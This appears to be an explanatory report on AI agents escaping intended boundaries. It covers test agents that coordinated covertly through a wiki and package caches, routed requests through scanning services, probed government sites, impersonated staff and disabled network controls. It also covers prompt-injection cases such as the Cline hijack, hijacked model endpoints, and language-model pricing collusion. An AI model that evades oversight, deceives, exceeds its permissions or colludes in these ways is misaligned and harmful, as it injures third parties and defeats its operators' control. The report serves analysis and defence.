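For two agents to communicate this way, the second must be able to see what the first changed. Most websites keep their records of requests private, so only the site's owner can normally see that a read happened. A public visit counter lets other readers see it too, and by Goguen and Meseguer's test it connects everyone who can raise the counter to everyone who can see it. A wiki can carry much more, because its pages hold whole messages and anyone can read them. Only reading a copy the operator already holds leaves no trace outside, and an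 agent that needs today's figures can't rely on old copies.

### What the posts were for

Each of the agents' tasks was a series of questions, usually five. In one recorded case, an agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question and then a break of 43 minutes and 30 seconds. It didn't know what the later questions would be, but it could spend the break searching the web and running experiments. Answers and methods from other agents were therefore useful, especially if those agents had already worked on the same data.

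The first successful posts, on 24 May, were lists of links useful for the tasks. According to Willison, a human moderator noticed them on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. Activity jumped on 16 June, when the agents began to address one another directly, and they made roughly 13,000 edits over the next week. They asked for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their sandbox limits. On 20 June one agent posted such a method, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked.

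The agents also adapted to the moderator. On 19 June, one noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and saved a backup under a name beginning with ZZZ so that it would survive longest. Some agents posed as moderators. Others tried to predict which questions they would get next, or set up regular signals to find out when their runs would end. Nearly all the editing stopped on 22 June, probably because OpenAI intervened, though there was one more burst on 1 and 2 July.

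Von Arx and colleagues could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki, because the chains of thought are internal to OpenAI. A post asking for an answer is good evidence that the agent wanted the answer, but weaker evidence of whether the agent understood this as cheating. Von Arx and colleagues also don't know whether the exercise was part of training or testing, which matters because training could have reinforced the use of the wiki.

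### Whether this was the group that attacked Hugging Face

Von Arx and colleagues think the wiki agents were probably distinct from those that used the package server and attacked Hugging Face. One reason, Fortune (2026) reported, is that the wiki agents had authorised access to the web, whereas the Hugging Face attackers first had to break out of their restricted environment. Their tasks also differed, with the attackers taking a cybersecurity test and the wiki agents looking up statistics. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

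The dates fit this view for the attack itself, because the last wiki posts came on 2 July and OpenAI started the tests that led to the attack on 8 July, according to Redwood Research. The earlier dates are less helpful, because agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May, one day before an agent left its first request for help on the package server, and both kinds of communication continued into June. The evidence supports the claim that these were different runs on different tasks, but it does not show that the behaviour arose independently. OpenAI attributes the agents' habit of contacting one another to their training, and models in both groups may have had similar training.

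Reuters later counted at least ten more sites that agents had used in the same way as the wiki, and Fortune reported twelve.

### From a scanning service to Australian government sites

Agents also used other people's tools to do more with a read-only connection. The security service urlquery.net opens web addresses in its own browser and publishes a report on what happened. An agent that can only fetch pages can ask the service to open an address and then fetch the report, which gives it the use of a full browser outside its operator's network. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents between November 2025 and September 2026. The evidence for November is weak, and the researchers are more confident about the activity from 6 March onwards.

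On 6 March an agent tried to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics. A direct request failed, and so did a service that turns web pages into plain text, so the agent got the scanning service to run a small program for it. Thousands of scans from mid-April onwards used the same technique. Many of them sought data from the same sources as the wiki agents, and this traffic collapsed on the same day as the posts on the wiki.

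In three cases, the agents then looked for security holes in the sites that held the data. They probed the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government body that publishes health statistics, on 20 and 21 June. None of these agents had a cybersecurity task, and all had failed to get the data by ordinary means. Cable and colleagues link the second and third attempts to the wiki agents by their targets, methods and timing. *Rogue AI Agents Hacked a Government Website* (Aleinikov, 2026) describes three sites as hacked, but Cable and colleagues found only a few probes at each and no sign that any had succeeded. They add that public records are incomplete and that they can't rule out a success elsewhere.

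Different evidence confirmed the Australian breach. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported this as a breach of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Cable and colleagues think their findings probably overlap with the events Albanese described, but their published scans cover the AIHW, not Medicare, so the scans can't establish which Medicare files the agents reached.

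Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, spent 48 hours examining the public traces and found somewhat more. On 21 June an agent had posted on the wiki asking for exact prescription figures for local areas in the state of Victoria and for ways to retrieve them. Agents also reached the AIHW's staging system, where staff prepare changes before the public sees them, and some of their requests returned data, including a workbook of monthly prescriptions. As far as Majid and colleagues know, all the data was already public. They found similar requests to staging systems at Data USA, the health research institute IHME and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

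These results are compatible with those of Cable and colleagues, because anyone who knows a staging system's address may be able to use it without breaking in. Reaching one is still a sign that the agents had gone beyond the pages meant for visitors. It is not known whether they also saw anything sensitive, because Majid and colleagues found that some of the agents' methods left records that are now erased or inaccessible.

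### A fictional company with a real address

Cybersecurity tests need a target for the model to attack, so testers often invent a company and simulate its network. Irregular, a firm that runs such tests for AI developers, gave one invented company a name that turned out to match a real internet domain. It normally checks for this, but the domain was little known and the first review missed it, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The instructions gave the model the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated network. In the vast majority of runs, the model stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, it tried to get into the real domain, which it could reach because the test environment had internet access.

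OpenAI disclosed what appears to be the same failure. According to a summary of its account by the software company Hexnode, one of OpenAI's models mistook a real website for the fictional target, exploited a basic flaw, and found and used credentials associated with the site. OpenAI said this was not a sandbox escape. Irregular paused the tests and told the affected third parties. When OpenAI made its disclosure, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

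The model's mistake was fairly understandable, because its task was to attack a company of that name and it reached a real website with that name. But the real domain was not on its list of internal addresses, and a careful human tester would probably have stopped to ask about it. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, so the confusion was avoidable, but the testers had no network controls to stop the runs that left it.

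Anthropic had reported similar failures on 30 July. Three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python software, and it ran on 15 systems. Such a package can cause harm beyond the targeted organisation, because anyone who installs it runs its code.

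In another case, Google's Gemini models escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies, according to a September Wall Street Journal report mentioned in Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. "Escaped" could mean that the models defeated a barrier or that they used a connection the testers had left open, and the two problems need different fixes.

### Tests with the internet switched on

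The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a different kind of failure in late July. Its agents acted against real people and organisations, but no model escaped a sandbox, according to an institute statement quoted by CyberScoop. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as was standard in its cybersecurity tests, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber requests. It relied on the agents to attack only the targets in the exercise.

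The tests took place from 25 to 28 July and consisted of 122 runs on two challenges. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The technology site Noqta reports that these occurred in 10 runs, about 8% of the total. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. This doesn't show that Mythos 5 was more prone to such actions, because the comparison also depends on how many runs each model had, and a single run could include several actions.

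In the most serious case, agents attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install). They used fake identities and interacted with real users on GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop code. The attempts failed, and the institute (AISI) knows of no harm. AISI says its design choices contributed to the outcome and that the models are not commercially available in the configurations it tested. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and planned an independent review by METR.

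Those caveats limit what we can infer from the incident about ordinary use, where a customer's agent would normally have the filters on. But AISI, which specialises in testing this kind of ability, also said that the agents' behaviour went further than it had anticipated. Other operators that give agents an open connection and trust them to stay on task have less reason than AISI to be confident that they will.

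### Epoch AI and the copied website

In October, agents in another safety test repeatedly reached the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for AI models. Trajectory Labs, a research company, was testing what agents do when their task is impossible. It told them to obtain the official answers to FrontierMath problems that do not exist, and repeatedly instructed them never to stop or give up. The agents reportedly ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its usual safeguards on, but only Trajectory Labs has identified the model, and Epoch AI has not verified it.

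On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live site for administrators' credentials and records of FrontierMath evaluations. According to the Russian-language site AndreyEx, Epoch AI noticed them and opened a hotline for them to write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages over the hotline and 36,411 requests to a decoy set up by Epoch AI. Some posed as Epoch AI employees, and others claimed to be engineers or auditors who needed the data. The agents tried more than 200 times to open the evaluation records. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that no private data was accessed in any of the October events.

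Trajectory Labs found out from the agents' transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. Trajectory Labs changed the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, so that Epoch AI's name led to the copy. This only redirected agents that looked up the name, and the real site was still online at its numerical address. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy, worked out the real address and connected to it directly. Trajectory Labs blocked the addresses they had used, but one agent switched to another address. Trajectory Labs then filtered out direct connections, but an agent fetched the site's public pages through an outside service that reads web pages on request, much as OpenAI's agents had used the scanning service.

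The agents also used a shared cache of software packages as a message board. One posted a way past the defences of a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, and another used it to get credentials and finish its task. OpenAI attributed its own agents' messages to what its models had learned in training. If these agents did run on a Google model, that explanation can't depend on anything specific to OpenAI. Google may train its models to collaborate in similar ways, or a shared store and an impossible task may be enough to lead a capable model to leave messages. Argon might also have learned of the package server from public reports, which had been appearing since August, so the resemblance to OpenAI's case isn't clear evidence for either explanation.

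From 26 October Epoch AI took part knowingly, understanding that the agents would have internet access. The agents sent over 65,000 requests to the decoy and again impersonated staff. Trajectory Labs then moved to environments with no internet connection and added a fake control that appeared to block the network. The agents disabled it in all three completed runs. As AndreyEx points out, this did not breach any real isolation, but it does show that the agents were willing to remove a barrier they had no reason to think they were allowed to remove. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Trajectory Labs has admitted procedural failings, including running experiments without the consent of the organisation affected. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reported that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

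### How the boundaries differed

| Case | Boundary the operator assumed | What crossed it | Did the agents know the target was real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSE wiki | Agents can read the web but not write to it | Edits sent as reads | Almost certainly; they watched a moderator delete their pages |
| AIHW and other data sites | Agents can only fetch pages | Probes, some sent through outside services | Almost certainly; the task called for real statistics |
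| Irregular's test | The target exists only in a simulation | Attacks on a real domain of the same name | Probably not, on OpenAI's account |
| AISI's tests | Agents attack only the targets in the exercise | Approaches to real GitHub users and projects | Unclear |
| Epoch AI, 23 October | A local copy replaces the real site | Direct connections to the real site | Yes; some agents had recognised the copy |

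OpenAI knew that the wiki agents had a path to the web but had listed it as one-way. Irregular was wrong about who was at the other end of its connection. AISI knew that its agents could reach GitHub but had not expected them to use it for an attack. Trajectory Labs had overlooked that the real site could be reached by its numerical address.

It is hardest to judge what the agents knew about their targets in AISI's case. AISI writes in its technical paper that the activity affected "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", but that wording doesn't show whether the agents thought they were real. An agent that invents a GitHub identity evidently expects somebody to look at it, but it might also invent one in a realistic simulation, which could include simulated people to deceive.

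The answer affects which remedies could work. If an agent attacks a real company because it thinks the company is fictional, giving the fictional company a name that nobody else uses and stating clearly what is real may be enough. Some of the agents in the Epoch AI case had already worked out which site was real. They were looking for answers that were not available from a copy, so labeling the copy more clearly would not have stopped them.

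## How outsiders secretly use an AI system's connections

In the cases so far, AI agents themselves found paths that their operators had overlooked, mostly during tests, as Sharma notes in *From chatbots to hackers* (2026). Outsiders can also exploit AI systems in everyday use, through paths that the operator set up for its own purposes. The operator knows these paths exist but doesn't know who else is using them or what for.

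### Agents that follow the wrong instructions

The wholesaler's agent has to read every invoice, so anyone who sends one can give it text to read. An ordinary accounting program would store that text without acting on it. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the invoice as one sequence of text. It has learned to follow instructions, and nothing in the sequence reliably separates the instructions it should follow from the text it is only supposed to read.

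*Hunting for AI Hackers* explains that a request added at the end of an input can override what came earlier. Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. The project behind the paper used the same effect for defence, planting instructions on a decoy server so that visiting AI agents would reveal themselves.

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code, on a commercial computer shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could tell it where to save their debugging output. One customer gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory and which the customer had no permission to change, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

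A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Hardy's compiler had some authority from the company and some from the customer, and no way to specify which it was using when it wrote to a file. An access check would not have caught the problem, because the compiler was allowed to write there.

The invoice agent is in the same position when a supplier's small print includes an instruction to skip the price check. The supplier can't approve a payment, but the agent can draft one. The agent's case is harder than the compiler's because the compiler received the file name in a fixed place, identified as the customer's input. An agent has to work out from the text itself which sentences are instructions and who is entitled to give them, and an attacker can write the text to mislead it.

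The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on its permissions. Simon Willison calls one combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that outsiders control, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a malicious message, look up confidential data and send it out without exceeding its permissions.

The developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could file on GitHub. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed how instructions in a bug report's title could take over that agent. An attacker could then tamper with a cache that the agent's environment shared with Cline's release process, and so obtain the credentials for publishing new versions. On 17 February, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users'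 machines. Users downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it. Khan believed that someone had found his test of the method and used it against Cline.

OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the damage was small compared with what the same access would have allowed. The case involved two hidden connections. Cline's developers knew that the public could write to their agent but hadn't recognised that the public could also direct it. They had also overlooked the path from the agent through the cache to the release process.

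The attacker can be an AI agent. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that during its failed supply-chain attack in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, Claude Mythos 5 filed a fake bug report containing an injection meant to trick AI coding assistants into running malicious code. No hijacking was confirmed. Mythos 5 also left public instructions for reusing the accounts and tools it had created, and later agents in the tests found and followed them. Those agents may not have needed to be tricked, since the instructions helped with their own task.

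Attackers' measured success rates depend heavily on what the agent is doing and how many tries they get. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successes in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, about 18% of single attempts succeeded. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in about 79% of cases, or 57% with the safeguards on. Anthropic has since released several newer models, which may resist attacks better.

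If every attempt had the same independent 18% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.82ⁿ, which is about 86% after ten attempts and practically 100% after 200. The measured 79% is lower, which suggests that some attacks fail however often they are repeated, while others succeed quickly. A low success rate per attempt is only moderately reassuring for the wholesaler, because a supplier who sends one invoice every working day gets 200 attempts in less than a year, all by the usual route.

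### An AI company's server as a relay

Outsiders can also use an AI service without involving a model. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) analyses a backdoor, a program that gives intruders lasting access to a machine. The company's incident response team discovered it in July 2025 while investigating a break-in at an organisation. The intruders had been inside the organisation's systems for several months, apparently for long-term spying.

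Intruders need a way to send commands to the machines they have taken over, but an alert may go off if those machines contact an unfamiliar server. The SesameOp malware instead used OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface through which other companies' programs could create custom AI assistants and store messages for them. The intruders had the key to an OpenAI account, where they left commands for the machines to collect.

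The backdoor checked the account for entries. An entry could contain an instruction to wait or point to a stored message containing an encrypted command. If it pointed to a message, the backdoor fetched the message, deleted it from the account, then decrypted and ran the command. It then encrypted the result, stored it as a new message and added an entry to show that the result was ready. The intruders could collect the result without connecting directly to the victim's machine.

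The victim's logs would have shown encrypted traffic to OpenAI, whose services many organisations use. The intruders had also loaded their code into Microsoft's developer tools, so the program making the contact could look legitimate too. Someone who knew that this tool had no reason to contact OpenAI might have become suspicious, but a rule that checked only the destination would have allowed the traffic.

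OpenAI could see an account storing and fetching messages, which is what the interface was for. A joint review with Microsoft found that the account had made few API calls and used none of OpenAI's models, so checks on model inputs and outputs had nothing to examine. The stored text was unreadable without the key, and OpenAI could not see the victim's machine, where the text became a command.

OpenAI disabled the account and its key after Microsoft shared its findings. This implies that OpenAI hadn't recognised the activity before then, though Microsoft doesn't say so outright. Microsoft found the backdoor by searching the infected machines for developer tools that had loaded unusual software libraries.

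The intruders used the interface as designed, so OpenAI had no flaw to fix. OpenAI scheduled the Assistants API for retirement in August 2026, but this removes only one possible relay. Any service that lets a customer write something and read it back later can serve as another. OpenAI's own agents later directed captured machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face in much the same way. SesameOp is therefore weak evidence about the dangers of AI models, but better evidence that an operator can't assume traffic is harmless just because it goes to a respected AI company's address.

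### Models that work for strangers

In other attacks, outsiders use the model itself at the victim's expense. Some organisations run a model on their own server and leave its endpoint, the network address where it accepts requests, open to the internet without a password. Others pay an AI company for access, and an outsider obtains the key that identifies them as the customer. Security researchers call the theft of such access LLMjacking.

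The simplest use of a stolen model is as a free chatbot, but it can also plan an attack. The attacker's program sends the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model chooses a tool, the program runs it against a target and reports the result, and the model chooses the next step. The model's owner sees only requests for text, while the target sees an attack from another machine, so neither has an obvious reason to link the requests to the attack.

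In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured the instructions for an agent of this kind, using a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators evidently took the decoy for a real model, because they sent it their complete instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Symantec published its findings on 21 October. The operators used the name Skynet for a mode in which the agent was to keep finding and infecting targets without asking for permission, though news reports have used it for the agent itself.

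The instructions listed about 74 tools. The agent was to search the internet for weak systems, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It was also to look for more leaked keys and open endpoints, so that each theft could provide the computing power for the next. A day later, a second request reached the decoy from a different address, containing a disguised script for installing cryptocurrency software, apparently on servers that manage security cameras.

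Using a stranger's endpoint saves the attackers money, hides who they are, and protects them from losing their own accounts. If an AI company notices the abuse of a stolen key, the account is in the victim's name, so banning the customer would punish the victim. If the victim runs the model on its own server, no AI company is in a position to notice the abuse.

Symantec's decoy recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for open models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files, so the total covers far more than the Skynet agent. It also doesn't show how many attackers there were, since one group can send requests from many addresses. The attackers had switched to a different address for the second request.

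The decoy could not show how many victims there were either. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, it ran none of the attackers' tools, so it recorded their plan but not its results. The 100,000-step limit is part of that plan, and nobody has reported how many steps the agent completed. A real model might also have refused. The operators seem to have expected this, because they included long passages designed to overcome refusals and presented password theft as routine programming work.

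Some of the coverage went further than this evidence supports. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that the agent installed cryptocurrency software and stole credentials, though it acknowledges that Symantec did not say how many attacks succeeded. The decoy is evidence only that somebody had built the agent and was trying to run it on other people's models.

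Other observations make it unlikely that this was a one-off project. In January 2026, *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) described bots that put that question to every server they found, since a sensible answer would show that they had found an open model they could use. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that between March and May, three separate operators used decoy endpoints belonging to the security company Zenity to power their own tools, two of which were autonomous frameworks for breaking into systems. One of those operators was targeting a live French auction site, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026).

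Infobae also cites a survey by the security companies SentinelLabs and Censys that found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. About half could take actions as well as generate text. The number of servers that attackers have actually used may be much smaller.

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled several cases in 2026 in which attackers broke into cloud accounts to use the victims' computing power and AI allowances. Charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). In one case, a network of compromised machines made millions of requests in about 24 hours. Thieves also resell such access through underground shops.

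None of these victims has a reported link to the Skynet agent. Incident responders probably see the most expensive cases, because companies notice a large bill. An attacker who used a small share of a busy company's allowance might go unnoticed for much longer. On a company's own server, the attacker's use may not produce a separate bill and may only slow the machine slightly.

### Customers with a false story

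Outsiders can also get a model's help by opening accounts and lying about what they want. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

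The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were running defensive tests. They also split the operation into smaller technical tasks that looked routine on their own. Security companies make similar requests, and a model usually cannot independently check who its user is.

GTG-1002's agent, Claude, followed instructions from its actual users, who had lied to it, and supplied them with skill and labour. It was not a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it had no permissions at the thirty organisations for them to use. A wholesaler's agent is a confused deputy when it obeys instructions in a supplier's invoice, because the supplier gains the use of the wholesaler's permissions. Stopping an agent from obeying text in documents would not have prevented GTG-1002's use of Claude, because the instructions came from the account holders.

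People also kept more control than the Skynet instructions envisaged. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. These included when to move from exploring a system to attacking it and which data to take.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity continued long enough to stand out, even though the false story had worked on the model. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the affected organisations. It could do this because the model ran on its own servers, where it could examine all of an account's requests together. Tasks that look harmless one at a time can look suspicious as a series. OpenAI had no comparable record in the SesameOp case, and the owner of an unprotected model may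 not keep one.

Outside researchers criticised Anthropic's account almost at once. The best-founded complaint, from Kevin Beaumont and others, was that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that outsiders need to confirm the campaign and check their own systems for the same attackers. Anthropic also published little of its evidence for attributing the campaign to China, so readers have to take the attribution on trust, though it may be right.

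Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* says that the AI Incident Database is independently tracking the case. The database collects published reports of incidents but does not investigate the incidents itself, so its tracking is not independent confirmation.

The 80 to 90% figure also calls for caution, because Anthropic did not explain in detail how it measured the share, and the result depends on what one counts. If a model sends a thousand requests while a person makes five decisions, the model has done nearly all the work by volume, but the five decisions may have determined the outcome. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The mistake was embarrassing in a report about the speed of AI attacks, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the campaign took place.

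Beaumont also objected that the attackers used familiar, freely available tools. Anthropic had already acknowledged this, but claimed that the way the agent combined them was new. In a 2026 analysis, Anthropic fitted all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity into the existing categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. However, it found that the catalogue had no entries for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous attackers, such as letting an AI agent direct a whole operation. Defenders can therefore recognise each step of such an attack without having a standard name for the agent's role in directing it.

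Dan Tentler, a security specialist, doubted that the attackers could have got such good results from models that so often refuse or fail when other people use them. Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, which partly supports him. But later events have weakened his objection. Help Net Security reports that by November 2026 Google had found a server on which several AI models worked together to compare web applications before and after security updates, identify the flaw and launch an attack. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers find and exploit flaws automatically, with no person involved.

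## How automated systems affect one another without anyone intending it

Automated systems can also affect one another when they respond to each other's outputs, or when one learns from data that another produced. This can happen even if nobody has broken in, no agent has exceeded its permissions and every program does what its owner wanted.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained why such effects can be hard to foresee and hard to stop. He described two properties of technologies such as nuclear plants. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see or understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part quickly causes changes in others, leaving little slack or time to intervene. Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems with both properties,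 because small failures eventually combine in unexpected ways and their effects spread before anyone understands what is happening.

The wholesaler's faulty currency table shows the difference. The manager did not expect one run to affect sixty others through a folder, which is an example of interactive complexity. The coupling is loose if the drafts wait overnight for her approval, because she has time to find the cause, and tight if the bank pays each draft within seconds, before she knows there is a problem.

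Perrow's accidents begin with something failing. Programs that respond to one another can go badly wrong even though none of them has failed.

### Two pricing rules that fed each other

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen checked the page repeatedly over the following days and worked out what the two sellers' programs were doing, as he recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

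Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's. Some hours later, the rival set its own price at 1.270589 times the new figure. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

an increase of about 27% a day, which doubles a price roughly every three days. A book that started at $100 would cost about $11,600 after 20 rounds, $1.35 million after 40 and $23.4 million after 52. Eisen saw only the last part of the climb, so the real starting price and date are unknown.

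Both rules made sense on their own. The cheaper seller presumably had a copy and wanted the lowest price by a small margin. Eisen guessed that the other seller had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. If someone ordered the book, it would have had to buy a copy from its rival, so it needed to charge more than the rival's price.

The fault came from the way the two programs interacted. Prices rise when the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and fall when it is below 1. If one seller undercuts the other by 0.17%, prices rise when the other's mark-up is above about 0.17%. If both sellers had undercut each other, the same loop would have pushed the price towards zero. Testing either program on past prices would have found nothing wrong, because past prices do not change in response to the prices a program sets.

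Each seller knew that its own price followed its rival's, but apparently neither knew that the rival's price also followed its own. The two-way connection was therefore hidden from both.

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day the cheaper seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed. The other seller's price soon dropped to $134.97, again about 1.27 times as much, so its program was evidently still running the same rule. If the cheaper seller had reset its price but kept its own rule, both prices would have started climbing again.

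This happened on a live marketplace, but the two sellers' programs were loosely coupled. They updated their prices once a day, so either seller had weeks to notice, and a maximum price in either program would have stopped the increase. If the programs had updated every second, the book's price would have risen from $100 to $23 million in under a minute.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

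The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules, but other pricing programs learn by trial and error which prices are profitable. Two such programs can settle on high prices without being instructed to. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this in simulated markets. In its basic set-up, two firms sell similar products. In each period, they simultaneously choose one of 15 prices each, knowing only what both charged in the previous period.

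The programs use Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(*s*, *a*) is the estimated long-run profit from charging price *a* when last period's prices were *s*. With 225 possible pairs of past prices and 15 prices to choose from, the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q(*s′*, *a′*)]

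Here *s′* is the pair of prices the firms have just charged, and the last term is the highest estimate among the prices the program could charge next. α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ, usually 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

The results can be compared with two benchmark prices. At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price would earn the two firms the most in total. The following profits are calculated from the study's demand formula, assuming 100 potential customers and a unit cost of $1.

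| What the firms charge | Firm A's profit per period | Firm B's profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the monopoly price, $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| A undercuts to $1.66 while B stays at $1.92 | $41 | $20 |
| Both charge the competitive price, $1.47 | $22 | $22 |

A makes a one-time gain of about $7 by undercutting B. If B responds with a price war that takes both firms to the competitive price, A loses about $11 in every period of the war. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable if B reliably retaliates for even one period.

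The programs learned to retaliate when one cut its price. The other charged low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the earlier level. Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% (competitive) to 100% (monopoly). They tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and amount of experimentation, and average profits were between 70% and 90% for every combination. With three or four firms, the effect was weaker but still substantial.

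They also tested cases where retaliation could not work. Programs that remembered no past prices, and so could not punish a price cut, earned only slightly more than competitive profits. When δ fell to 0.35, so that programs cared little about future losses, profits dropped from over 80% to 16% on the same scale, and the coarse price steps alone could account for about 12 of those 16 points. This is good evidence that retaliation kept prices up, and that the programs could compete when competing was their best option.

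Such programs might not get this far in a real market. With mid-range settings, they took about 850,000 periods on average to settle on a strategy. That is more than 2,300 years if prices change daily, and over a year and a half if they change every minute. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this problem but add that prices began to rise much earlier. Later critics also objected that competitors could exploit such programs. Calvano and colleagues had found little room for that once the programs finished learning, but had left open whether a rival could exploit them while they learned.

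### The same result with language models

A language model comes already trained, so the objection about learning time does not apply. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents running GPT-4 into nearly the same simulated market. In each period, an agent received its costs, the prices and its own sales from up to 100 earlier periods, and the notes it had written for itself the period before. Its instructions, in everyday language, were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation or retaliation, or that the competitor was a computer. The agents could affect each other only through their prices.

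The experiment had 42 runs of 300 periods, 21 with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged exploration and pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level under both, but they were much higher under the first, where total profits came close to those of a monopoly. The agents given the first set already knew that lower prices sell more, which they confirmed when the researchers asked. The wording therefore seems to have changed what the agents gave weight to, and a shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about its effect on competition.

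Some of the agents' notes warned against starting a price war. To test whether such notes mattered, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. The agent set a substantially higher price than it had with its original notes. But only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so this concern is probably one of several causes of the high prices.

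Two findings suggest that the agents did not price high only because they ran on the same model. The agents responded to each other, cutting their prices after a competitor's cut and raising them after a rise, with an effect that faded over several periods. Prices also stayed high when the firms used different pricing programs. An updated version of the paper, from August 2026, reports that the main results hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

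Simulated agents can also coordinate on things other than price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments in which firms run by language models with lasting memory sold several products. The firms divided the market by specialising, without communicating directly. The paper also describes work by Affonso (2026) on online marketplaces where shoppers use AI agents to choose products. The marketplace and its sellers can separately learn to exploit the shopping agents' biases, and their strategies reinforce each other and harm the customer.

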